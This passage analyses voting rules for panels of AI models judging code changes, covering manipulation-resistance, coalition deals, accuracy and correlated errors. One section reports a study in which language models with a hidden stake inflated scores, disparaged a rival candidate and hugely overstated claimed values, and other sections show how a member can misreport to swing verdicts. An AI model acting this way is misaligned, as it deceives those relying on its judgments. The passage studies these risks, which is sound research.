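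Under the conclusion-based rule, the panel counts only the votes on C, so a member that cares only about the outcome has no incentive to lie. The drawback is that the panel gives no reasons for its decision. It rejects the change without determining whether the tests or the security needs work.

The protection weakens if members care about what others will infer from the verdict. Under the team's policy, approval implies that the tests are adequate. If model 2's main goal is to get that on record, it can vote for approval against its own judgment, and with model 1's vote, the change passes.

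A distance-based rule is not independent, because it uses every answer to determine every verdict. In the code example, three sets of judgments tie. If the tie-breaker favours approval, model 2 can get the change rejected by rejecting P, Q and C. The set that accepts only Q then wins because it has three disagreements, fewer than any other set. The same false answer about the tests also defeats the premise-based rule.

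### Thresholds high enough to prevent contradictions

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, study quota rules, which accept a proposition if enough members accept it. The threshold can differ between propositions, and even between a proposition and its negation. These are the only independent and monotonic rules that treat all members equally and leave every verdict open until the members vote. A panel that wants strategy-proofness and equal treatment therefore has to choose among them.

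Majority voting is a quota rule, and it can produce contradictions, as in the code example. A higher threshold can prevent them. The threshold needed depends on the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but can be if any one of them is removed. In the code example, this set is P, Q and not-C. If the largest such set has *k* propositions, the panel is sure to avoid contradictions exactly when the threshold is more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members.

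This can be proved by counting rejections. Suppose *n* members vote and a proposition needs *m* votes to be accepted. Each member is consistent, so it rejects at least one of the *k* propositions, which makes at least *n* rejections in total. An accepted proposition has at most *n* − *m* rejections, so if the panel accepted all *k*, there would be at most *k*(*n* − *m*) rejections. The panel therefore cannot accept all *k* propositions if *k*(*n* − *m*) is less than *n*.

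With *k* = 3, the threshold must be more than two thirds, which for three models means unanimity. No proposition in the code example has unanimous support, and neither does any negation, so the panel settles nothing. Longer checklists raise the threshold further. If approval requires ten criteria, the largest minimal inconsistent set contains those ten and the denial of approval, so the threshold must exceed ten elevenths. A panel of eleven or fewer models would again need unanimity.

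A larger panel can settle more questions, but it may leave gaps where its verdicts imply a conclusion it doesn't reach. With nine models, a threshold of seven is high enough for the code example. Suppose seven models accept P and seven accept Q, but only five accept both. The panel then accepts both premises but reaches no verdict on approval, although its policy implies one. Dietrich and List prove that when all thresholds are equal, only unanimity prevents such gaps on an agenda with a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions. If a script fills the gap by deriving C from P and Q, votes on P affect C again, and a member can block approval by giving a false answer about the tests.

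Unequal thresholds can settle propositions that an equal unanimity threshold would leave open. The veto rule requires all three models to accept P, Q or C but only one to accept not-P, not-Q or not-C, so it rejects all three propositions in the code example. To guarantee consistent results, the thresholds across each minimal inconsistent set must add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of propositions in the set. For P, Q and not-C, they add up to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, which is more than 6. A developer can check these inequalities before running the panel, and the number of inequalities depends on the agenda, not on the number of models.

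Some agendas allow no such solution. Suppose the panel considers only the tests and also votes on whether "approve exactly when the tests cover the change" is the right policy. If that statement counts as true whenever its two halves are both true or both false, no choice of thresholds gives verdicts that are always complete and consistent. An agenda setter can therefore remove a protection that the veto rule provided under a fixed policy by putting the policy itself to a vote.

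### Voting in sequence

A sequential rule avoids contradictions by letting earlier results override later votes, but this also lets members gain by misreporting their views. In Dietrich and List's example, a three-member government decides first whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, then whether military action is right if and only if the country has them, and finally whether to act. One minister believes there are no weapons, rejects the principle and wants action. If everyone votes honestly, majorities deny that there are weapons and accept the principle, which rules out action. If the minister instead votes that there are weapons and that the principle is correct, the government approves action.

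Voting on the conclusion first does not solve this. If the three models vote on C, then P, then Q, honest votes on C and P commit them to finding a security flaw. If Model 1 cares most about a correct finding on security, it can falsely reject C and P, and the panel then rejects both. The failed test requirement is enough to explain rejecting C, so the panel can still decide Q either way. Models 1 and 3 then find that there is no flaw.

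Dietrich and List prove that a sequential quota rule is strategy-proof essentially when its outcome does not depend on the order of the questions. The result assumes that the rule either settles every question or accepts everything its verdicts imply. Order makes no difference only if separate votes with the same thresholds would never conflict, so that earlier results never override later votes. Sequential majority voting with an odd number of members is independent of order only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two propositions. Sequential unanimity is always independent of order, but it again leaves many questions open.

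### Medians and averages

Many panels give scores or estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026) extend the analysis to such cases with an example in which three experts forecast a country's economy and all agree that GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
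| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The average is easy to manipulate. Expert 3's honest forecast for GDP is 2,756 billion, well below the average. If it reports 1,975 billion instead, the average falls to exactly 2,756 billion. Under the median rule, any report below 2,900 billion leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 2,900 billion can only move it further from expert 3's honest forecast. No expert can bring the median closer to its own estimate by exaggerating. The same holds for other fixed positions in the ranking, such as the second-lowest score in a panel of five, though these favour low or high values.

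But the medians are inconsistent. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since multiplying them gives 3,090 billion and the average GDP is about 3,016 billion.

A panel could restore consistency by multiplying the medians of the first two columns, but this is the premise-based rule again. Expert 2, which expects a GDP of 3,393 billion and wants the panel's figure to be higher, can report an output per worker of 120 thousand instead of 87 thousand. This raises the median in that column to 116 thousand and the derived GDP from 2,756 to 3,016 billion. The agenda setter also gains influence by choosing which two of the three quantities the experts estimate.

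Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet five conditions at once whenever a problem involves connections between three or more issues. The rule must accept every profile of consistent judgments, always give consistent results, treat members equally, stay neutral between any two positions that divide the panel, and leave no opportunity for manipulation. The veto rule meets all of these conditions except neutrality. If the models split between accepting everything and rejecting everything, the panel rejects everything even if only one model voted that way.

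### Hiding the other members' answers

The analysis so far assumes that a member knows how the others will vote. Terzopoulou's *Manipulating the Manipulators* (2017) studies members with less information. In her model, a member lies only if lying would help in at least one situation it considers possible and would do no harm in any other. Less information never makes a rule easier to manipulate under this assumption, and quota rules remain strategy-proof whatever the members know.

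Not knowing even one other member's vote can be enough to stop a member from manipulating the result. Under a rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of members accept it, a member that knows every other vote can always get the result it wants. If it doesn't know one of those votes, it can't tell whether switching its own would help or hurt, so it answers honestly.

*Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2019) shows that withholding a negligible amount of information can make the premise-based rule strategy-proof. The code example suggests why. Suppose model 2 cares mainly about blocking approval but would also like the panel to get the tests right. Its false answer on P is useful only if Q passes. If Q fails, the panel would have rejected the change anyway, and the lie only makes the finding on the tests wrong. A cautious model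 that cannot predict the vote on Q therefore answers honestly.

This does not stop a model that cares only about approval. Rejecting P can never turn a rejection into an approval, so such a model risks nothing by lying, however little it knows. A less cautious model may also risk lying if it thinks Q is likely to pass.

Terzopoulou and Endriss also show that adopting the most common complete set of judgments is strategy-proof when members know nothing about the other answers, but not when they have full information. If the tie-breaker in the code example favours model 1's set, model 2 can copy model 3's answers, give that set two votes and block the change. If model 2 didn't know the other answers, it might abandon a set that would have won with its vote.

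Developers can easily collect each model's answers before showing them to the other models. It is harder to keep the answers unpredictable, because a member that can run copies of the other models could ask the copies the questions first, as an agenda setter can.

### Members that coordinate

Strategy-proofness concerns one member acting alone. Botan and colleagues study what members can achieve by acting together, when each prefers outcomes that differ from its own judgments on as few propositions as possible.

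Two members cannot both gain by lying together under an independent and monotonic rule. One member's lie can help the other only on a proposition where they disagree, and the liar then loses as much as the other gains. For both to come out ahead, each would have to gain more from the other's lies than it loses from its own, which is impossible.

Three members of a panel can gain by misreporting their judgments together. Suppose five models vote by majority on whether a code change meets three unrelated requirements, covering tests, security and documentation. Models 1, 2 and 3 each think that a different requirement fails and the other two are met. Models 4 and 5 think that all three fail. If all five vote honestly, only two vote that any given requirement is met, so the panel rejects all three, and each of the first three models disagrees with two verdicts. If those three models instead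 vote that every requirement is met, all three requirements pass by three votes to two, and each of those models disagrees with only one verdict.

Botan and colleagues show that, for unrelated propositions and more than three members, every rule with one threshold for all propositions is open to this kind of deal, unless it accepts everything or rejects everything regardless of the votes. Majority voting in a panel of three is an exception. A model can change the result only when the other two disagree, so a three-way exchange cannot benefit all three.

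The veto rule does not share this exception. If models 1, 2 and 3 are the whole panel, their honest vetoes defeat all three requirements, but if they all withdraw their vetoes, all three pass. Whether this deal is worthwhile depends on the agenda. If the panel also votes on approval, which depends on meeting all three requirements, each model disagrees with two outcomes before the deal and two after it, because it now disagrees about approval as well. An agenda setter can therefore make the deal worthwhile by removing the vote on approval.

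Such deals are fragile if members can back out. Once the five-model panel has accepted all three requirements, model 1 would do better to restore its objection while the other two keep to the deal, because the verdicts would then match its own judgments exactly. Botan and colleagues prove that when members can back out, independent and monotonic rules resist manipulation by groups of any size, again assuming the rules treat all propositions and their negations alike. People who make a secret deal can usually back out, but models that follow a shared instruction may not be able to, for instance if one person controls several members' prompts.

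### Language models with a stake in the result

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested what happens when a prompt gives a model a stake in the verdict, which a model that grades code may not have. In their committee task, five models rate four candidates on several criteria from 0 to 20, discuss them and rate them again. One model has an undisclosed affiliation with a candidate, and the other four are neutral. They tested six models in the affiliated role over 1,080 runs.

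The researchers varied the strength of the interested model's favoured candidate, the reward for getting it chosen, and the instructions, which ranged from demanding honesty to permitting manipulation. They measured bias as the gap between the model's first private ratings of its favoured candidate and those of other candidates of similar quality. The candidate's strength had the largest effect, with an average slope of 0.603 across the six models, compared with 0.327 for the instructions and 0.181 for the reward. When the instructions demanded honesty, bias stayed below the 5 percent limit the researchers had set in advance. When they permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its candidate 20 out of 20 and comparable candidates 0 on every criterion.

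Claude Opus 4.7 manipulated its scores even without permission to be dishonest. In one run, a committee chose a conference speaker, and the prompt rewarded Claude for getting the weakest candidate selected but gave no instruction about honesty. Claude gave this candidate, a blogger with no record of academic talks, 62 out of 80 and an internationally renowned researcher 56. The neutral models gave the blogger between 18 and 34. In the discussion, Claude raised doubts about the researcher's schedule and argued that the others had undervalued the blogger's audience.

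These ratings show bias, but not necessarily strategic reporting. The affiliation may have changed the model's assessment rather than causing it to misreport that assessment, and Zaman and colleagues don't say which. The models also gave their first ratings before seeing anyone else's. The task did not require the calculation that model 2 makes in the code example, where a false answer to one question changes the verdict on another.

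Another of their tasks comes closer to deliberate misreporting. The prompt tells each of two copies of a model its true value for 100 tokens, and the copies then divide the tokens in proportion to the values they claim. No true value exceeded 100, but for four of the six models, at least 76 percent of the lies overstated the value by more than 200. When a penalty made lying a certain loss, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. A model with a stake in the outcome can therefore exaggerate greatly under a rule that rewards exaggeration, as averaging also does.

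Using the median would have limited the effect of the bias in the speaker example. Whatever score Claude gave the blogger, the median of the five scores would have stayed between 18 and 34. Under averaging, each extra 10 points from Claude would have added 2 points to the result. Neither rule prevents a member from influencing the others' scores through discussion.

Even under a strategy-proof rule, a member with a stake in the outcome may vote against its own judgment. The theorems assume that each member prefers the panel to agree with its judgment, but an affiliated model may favor its candidate even if it judges the candidate weak. Under an independent and monotonic rule, such a model can do no better on any question than vote for the answer it favors. Its vote is one among several under majority voting, but under the veto rule a single vote against a proposal blocks it.

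A team would also struggle to identify such members by testing them on a different task. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products.

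## How accurate are the rules that resist manipulation?

A rule can resist manipulation perfectly and still often be wrong. A rule that rejects every code change is immune to manipulation, and so is one that always follows the same member, but neither uses the panel's combined knowledge. In a panel of eleven models that err independently, the veto rule is hardly more accurate than rejecting everything, while the easily manipulated premise-based rule is right more than nine times in ten. However, real models share many of their errors, which can shrink the gap between the rules to a couple of percentage points.

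### The jury theorem

Most work on the accuracy of voting starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of members vote on one yes-or-no proposition, that each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

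If three members each have a competence of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such members, it is right 92.2 percent of the time.

The theorem covers a single proposition. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, extend it to decisions with two conditions, using the example of a university that grants tenure only for both good teaching and good research. The code example has the same structure, with test coverage (P) and security (Q) as the two conditions for approval (C). Their model also assumes that P and Q are independent and equally likely to be true, and that a member's errors about one are independent of its errors about the other.

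### Three rules compared

Suppose P and Q are each true half the time, and every member has a competence of 0.7 on each. Both premises are then true for a quarter of all changes, and only these changes deserve approval. Exactly one premise is true for half of the changes, and neither is true for the remaining quarter.

Under the premise-based rule with three members, each premise gets the right finding with probability 0.784.

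- If both premises are true, the panel has to get both right to approve the change, which happens with probability 0.784² = 0.615.
- If one is true, the panel approves wrongly only when it is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. The probability of this is 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169, so the verdict is right with probability 0.831.
- If neither is true, the panel approves wrongly only when it is wrong about both. The probability is 0.216² = 0.047, so the verdict is right with probability 0.953.

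Weighting the three cases by their frequency gives 0.25 × 0.615 + 0.5 × 0.831 + 0.25 × 0.953, or about 80.7 percent.

Under the conclusion-based rule, each member votes for approval only if it judges both premises true. It does so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if both are true, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if one is, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither is. Applying the majority formula to these numbers gives the panel's probability of approval. The veto rule requires all three members to vote for approval, so the panel approves a good change with probability 0.49³, or about 12 percent.

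| Chance of a right verdict (percent) | Both premises true | One true | Neither true | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based, 3 members | 61.5 | 83.1 | 95.3 | 80.7 |
| Conclusion-based, 3 members | 48.5 | 88.6 | 97.7 | 80.9 |
| Veto, 3 members | 11.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 77.5 |
| Premise-based, 11 members | 85.0 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 92.5 |
| Conclusion-based, 11 members | 47.3 | 98.5 | over 99.9 | 86.1 |
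| Veto, 11 members | under 0.1 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 75.0 |

One member deciding alone would be right 74.5 percent of the time, and a script that rejected everything would be right 75 percent. The eleven-member veto panel does no better than the script because it approves almost nothing.

Most of the pattern comes from the cases in the first column, where both premises are true. A member votes for approval in these cases only if it judges both premises correctly, which happens just 49 percent of the time. Each member is therefore slightly worse than chance on the conclusion, and the jury theorem works in reverse, so a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. The premise-based rule avoids this because it pools the votes on each premise, where members are better than chance, before combining the results.

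*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) shows that when both premises are true, a large panel almost always reaches the right verdict under either rule if competence on each premise is above √0.5, about 0.707. If competence is between 0.5 and 0.707, the premise-based rule is still almost always right, but the conclusion-based rule is almost always wrong. A competence of 0.7 is just below the threshold, so the conclusion-based rule's overall accuracy falls from 86.1 percent with 11 members to about 82 percent with 1,001, and approaches 75 percent as the panel grows further.

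Below the threshold, separate majority votes also contradict each other more often as the panel grows. In one of List's scenarios, which is close to the case here, each member accepts both premises with probability 0.49, only P with probability 0.2, only Q with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.11. The chance of a contradiction is 12 percent with 3 members, 36 percent with 11 and 74 percent with 1,001. If the probability of accepting both premises rises to 0.51 and the probability of accepting neither falls to 0.09, the trend reverses in large panels, and the chance with 1,001 members is only 26 percent.

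The longer the checklist, the more accurate each member has to be. With ten criteria, a member has to be right on each about 93 percent of the time to recognise flawless work more often than not. Suppose three members are right on each criterion 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Flawless work then passes 75 percent of the time under the premise-based rule, 28 percent under the conclusion-based rule and 4 percent under the veto rule.

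The conclusion-based rule approves changes less readily, so it has an advantage when a change deserves rejection. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that it can be more accurate when the panel is small, competence is low and the premises are seldom true. For example, with three members and a competence of 0.7, if each premise is true for three changes in ten, the conclusion-based rule is right 89.5 percent of the time and the premise-based rule 87.1 percent. If each premise is true for six in ten, the premise-based rule is more accurate, at 77.3 percent against 75.6 percent.

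Agenda manipulation can also be beneficial. If a panel has eleven independent members like those above, a developer who replaces the question about approval with separate questions about tests and security makes its verdicts more accurate on average, whatever the developer's motive.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a code change has adequate tests but also a security flaw. If the panel finds the tests inadequate and misses the flaw, it correctly rejects the change, but a developer who relies on its findings will write more tests and leave the flaw in place.

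Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also measure how often a panel reaches the right verdict for the right reasons. Under the premise-based rule, this means the panel is right on both premises. The conclusion-based rule produces no panel findings on the premises, so there it means that a majority of members are each right on both.

By this standard the premise-based rule is always at least as good as the conclusion-based rule. If the same majority is right on both premises, then each premise has a majority that is right about it, but the reverse need not hold. With three members in the worked example, the premise-based rule is right for the right reasons 61.5 percent of the time, and the conclusion-based rule 48.5 percent. With eleven members, the figures are 85.0 and 47.3 percent. The conclusion-based rule's tiny lead in the three-member panel therefore comes entirely from correct rejections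 that rest on mistakes.

The veto rule does worse than either. If the panel applies it to P and Q separately, both findings are right 43 percent of the time with three members and only 26 percent with eleven, because a large panel finds fault with almost everything. A team that uses the findings to decide what to fix would do a lot of unnecessary work.

These results depend on a member's errors on P being independent of its errors on Q. List notes that if each member is right on one premise exactly when it is right on the other, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules always agree. In the worked example, three such members would approve a good change 78.4 percent of the time under either rule.

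### When one kind of error costs more

The percentages so far treat a false approval (merging a bad change) and a false rejection (blocking a good one) as equally serious. The same probabilities give these numbers of errors for every 1,000 changes, of which 250 are good:

| | False rejections | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based, 3 members | 96 | 96 |
| Conclusion-based, 3 members | 129 | 63 |
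| Veto, 3 members | 221 | 5 |
| Premise-based, 11 members | 38 | 38 |
| Conclusion-based, 11 members | 132 | 7 |
| Veto, 11 members | 250 | 0 |

In the three-member panel, the veto rule does the least harm once a false approval is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. Software can easily exceed that ratio, since a security flaw can do far more harm than a delay. The result also supports Ullah and Serwadda's choice of unanimity for database queries.

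In an eleven-member panel, errors under the premise-based rule do the least harm until a false approval is about 3 times as bad as a false rejection. The conclusion-based rule does the least harm from there to about 16 times, and the veto rule only beyond that, which is a much higher threshold than in a smaller panel. A team that wants the veto rule's resistance to manipulation therefore accepts less added harm from errors if its panel is small.

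*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the rate at which a rule rejects good cases with the rate at which it approves cases where exactly one premise is false, which are the easiest bad cases to approve by mistake. If the two rates count equally, the premise-based rule beats the conclusion-based rule for every odd panel size and every competence level above one half. This doesn't contradict Bovens and Rabinowicz, because the comparison ignores how common good and bad cases are. In the worked example, bad changes outnumber good ones three to one, which favours the stricter, conclusion-based rule.

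The ranking can change if false approvals carry more weight than false rejections. With three members, the premise-based rule stays ahead as long as false approvals' share of the total weight is below the members' competence. If competence is 0.7, false approvals can count up to 2.3 times as much as false rejections before the rule loses its lead.

Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise, the path-by-path rule. The panel approves a change if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P, and also outnumber those who reject Q. Suppose three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only P and two accept only Q. The conclusion-based rule rejects the change by four votes to three, but the path-by-path rule approves it, because the three who accept both premises outnumber the two who reject P and also the two who reject Q. The path-by-path rule is at least as strict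 as the premise-based rule and never stricter than the conclusion-based one. In panels of three or five, it gives the same verdicts as the conclusion-based rule. Any of the three rules can be the best, depending on competence and the weights.

### Members that want the panel to be right

These calculations assume that members report their judgments honestly. The theory of strategic reporting in the previous section covered members whose goal is for the panel to agree with them, but members whose only goal is for the panel to be right can also have a reason to misreport.

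Under the veto rule, for example, one member of a panel of eleven can affect approval only if the other ten all vote yes. If the others vote honestly, a member that accepts P but finds a security flaw should still vote yes, because when all ten approve, the odds that the change is good are more than 1,700 to 1, even given the member's finding. In a panel of three, the odds are still almost two to one.

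*Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2014) studies which rules make full use of members' private information when all members want true collective judgments and vote strategically. Quota rules do so in some cases but not all. A quota rule that gives members no reason to lie when they want agreement may therefore still fail to use all their information when they want the truth.

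*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) compares the premise-based and conclusion-based rules for strategic members. It finds that the premise-based rule uses information more efficiently in a panel of any finite size, but that the advantage is almost always negligible in large panels with independent opinions. For honest members whose competence is below 0.707, List found a large gap that grows with panel size. Strategic members can close this gap by adjusting their votes to the rule, for instance by sometimes voting to approve despite doubting one premise.

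Language models may or may not do this. Developers usually ask each model for its own judgment and don't explain how they will combine the answers, so the calculations for honest members are probably the better guide.

### Medians and the truth

The median resists exaggeration by individual members, and under ideal conditions the median of a large panel is also very likely to be correct. Dietrich and List prove this for panels that estimate several connected quantities. They assume that members are independent and equally competent, and that on every quantity each member has a better than even chance of not guessing too low and a better than even chance of not guessing too high. Under these assumptions, the chance that the median is exactly right never falls as the panel grows, and it approaches certainty.

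A member can meet this condition without being right very often. For example, a member that guesses too low 45 percent of the time, too high 45 percent, and exactly right 10 percent avoids each kind of error with probability 0.55, which is enough. The median guess of 3 such members is exactly right about 15 percent of the time. This rises to about 27 percent with 11 members, 69 percent with 101, and over 99 percent with 1,001.

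The theorem also gives a way to avoid inconsistent medians like those in the GDP example. True values are always consistent with one another, so if each median is almost certain to be true, the medians are almost certain to be consistent.

The assumptions rarely hold. The code example breaks one of them, even though majority voting is the median rule applied to yes (1) and no (0). When both premises are true, members with a 0.7 probability of judging each one correctly are right about approval only 49 percent of the time. Because they are not competent on every proposition, contradictions become more common in larger panels, as List found, instead of disappearing.

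Dietrich and List raise the more general objection that members often talk to each other or rely on the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. Evidence can also mislead, and then most members are likely to be wrong together. Their more realistic theorem allows competence to vary with the situation and requires only that competence above one half be more common than competence equally far below it. Larger panels are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy normally levels off below 100 percent. For example, if competence is 0.7 on nine questions in ten but 0.3 on the tenth, perhaps because a comment in the code wrongly describes a flaw as fixed, even an enormous panel is right only 90 percent of the time.

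### Nine models, about two votes

AI panels are an extreme case of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) put the same questions to nine models from seven developers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main tests, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

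Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated, from 0 for no relation to 1 for two models that always err together. The average on the first test was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes for the nine-model panel, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. The panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on the other two tests. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the 2.18 above about 2.6.

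Kohli then simulated nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes.

| Accuracy (percent) | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine models | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

The real panel fell about 8 to 22 points short of the simulated one, and it never clearly beat its best member. Shared difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the shortfall. Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it seems. On the first test, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had voted independently.

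The obvious remedies did not help much. Weighting models by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns from the votes, closed at most 11 percent of the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Choosing the best model from each developer lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers.

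Part of the correlation could come from the answer key, since the models may share a reasonable interpretation that most annotators did not choose. But this can't explain all of it, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed correct answers. The results may not carry over to code review, which Kohli did not test, and newer models may share different errors.

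### The calculation with shared errors

The worked example can include shared errors if some questions are harder than others for every member. To model this, the members' competence on each premise varies from one change to the next around an average of 0.7, with enough spread to produce a correlation of 0.39 between two members' errors. The figures below use a beta distribution, a standard model for a probability that varies, and treat the difficulty of P and Q as independent. In this model, all nine members are right on 32 percent of questions and all nine are wrong on 4 percent. Kohli's first test gave 29 and 5.1 percent, so the fit is fairly close.

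| Chance of a right verdict (percent) | 3 members, independent | 3 members, shared errors | 11 members, independent | 11 members, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 80.7 | 76.1 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Conclusion-based | 80.9 | 76.9 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| Veto | 77.5 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 76.6 |

The premise-based rule loses its large advantage, which relied on a big panel being nearly always right about each premise. Extra votes can't correct an error that most members make, so even an unlimited number of members would bring the rule to only about 78 percent. The three rules now differ by less than two points at either panel size, and the premise-based rule no longer leads. A team with such a panel loses very little accuracy by choosing the veto rule.

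However, the veto rule is less safe when members share errors. With three members, false approvals rise from about 5 to 33 per 1,000 changes, because when one model misses a flaw, the other two are more likely to miss it too. A panel with shared errors needs eleven members to bring the number back down to 5.

Shared errors also reduce the accuracy lost under dictatorship, which Dietrich's theorems often lead to. In Kohli's main tests, following the best single model would have lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the first test and raised it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. But a team can identify that model only by testing on questions that have known answers and resemble the panel's real work. The best model was Qwen3-32B on Kohli's first test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, though both tests used the same kind of question.

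## What does randomizing the order of questions achieve in principle?

Under a sequential rule, where earlier results bind later ones, whoever sets the order of questions can sometimes choose the verdict. Randomizing the order removes this power, but it makes the verdict in a disputed case depend on chance. The agenda setter can also still change the odds by splitting or combining questions.

### Earlier results bind later ones

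*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) provides the standard model. The panel starts with an initial verdict on each proposition, for instance from a separate majority vote, and considers the propositions in a given order. It follows each initial verdict unless earlier results imply the opposite, so the final judgments are always consistent. List thinks this procedure suits bodies whose decisions are hard to reverse because of precedent, cost or the loss of credibility.

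His main example is a government of three ministers that has to decide whether to raise spending on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. The ministers all agree that the budget can cover two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

| | Education | Health | Defence | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
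| Minister 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the government votes on taxes first. It unanimously rejects a tax rise, then approves more money for education and for health by two votes to one. Two ministers also favour more money for defence, but the earlier decisions leave none, so the government has to refuse it. If the government votes on the three spending items first, it approves them all and then has to raise taxes, although every minister is against it. An agenda setter who wants more defence spending would choose the second order.

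List proves that two orders can lead to contradictory outcomes exactly when the initial verdicts are inconsistent. Outcomes are contradictory if the panel accepts a proposition in one order and its negation in the other. If the initial verdicts are inconsistent, some of them imply a proposition and others imply its negation. The setter can put either group first, and the panel then has to accept what that group implies. In the code example, the verdicts on test coverage (P) and security (Q) together imply approval (C), while the majority against C is enough for a rejection. If the initial verdicts are consistent, the panel never has to overrule one of them, so no two orders can lead to contradictory outcomes.

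Even when a panel's verdicts are consistent, the order of questions can affect which ones it leaves undecided. In the earlier example of nine models with a threshold of seven, the panel has to accept C if it considers P and Q first. If it considers C and its negation first, neither gets enough votes, and C stays undecided.

The theorem also applies to a single agent. List imagines someone who finds each of five statements about compulsory national service plausible, although they contradict one another. This person can reason validly to the conclusion that such service is justifiable or that it is not, depending on where they start. Someone with consistent beliefs would avoid this problem, but a panel can still have it even if every member is consistent.

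### List's escape routes

List proves that no way of forming the initial verdicts makes the order irrelevant for every profile when three conditions hold: members may hold any consistent judgments, they all count equally, and the panel settles every proposition. Avoiding this result requires giving up one of these conditions.

If the panel does not have to settle every question, it can use the high thresholds described earlier. Unanimity makes the order irrelevant, but a smaller supermajority can still leave gaps, as in the nine-model example. If members do not have to count equally, the panel can let one member, a dictator, decide every question.

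The remaining route depends on the members' opinions. Suppose the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List calls this unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on everything, as in the earlier case of models that differ only in strictness, and every order gives the same result. The three code reviewers can't be arranged this way. Model 3 alone rejects P, model 2 alone rejects Q, and model 1 alone accepts C, so all three would have to be at the line's two ends.

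A program can check for alignment once the votes are in, but a developer cannot count on alignment beforehand. Random ordering is for cases in which all these methods fail or require too many resources.

### What a random order does

The code example has six possible orders. *Sequential aggregation of judgments* (Peleg and Zamir 2017) works through them for the court version of the same dilemma, and the results carry over directly.

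| Order | Tests cover it (P) | No security flaw (Q) | Approve (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, C or Q, P, C | yes | yes | yes |
| P, C, Q or C, P, Q | yes | no | no |
| Q, C, P or C, Q, P | no | yes | no |

The panel approves the change only when C comes last, which happens in two of the six orders. A setter who could previously choose the verdict now has a one-in-three chance of getting an approval. The three possible outcomes are the same three sets of judgments that tied under the distance-based rule, so in this case randomizing the order breaks the tie impartially.

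A random order overrules a majority only to keep the judgments consistent. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) prove that some order of questions can produce a set of judgments exactly when the set is consistent and no other consistent set preserves all the same majority verdicts and more. If the majority verdicts are consistent with one another, only one set meets this condition, so the order makes no difference.

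But the lottery ignores the size of each majority. In the budget example, if the limit on spending is fixed, the government follows the majority on the first three items and has to overrule it on the last. Taxes come last with probability 1/4, and the government then raises them against the wishes of every minister. The distance-based rule would never do this, because raising taxes and approving every spending item produces six disagreements with the ministers, while refusing one spending item produces only four.

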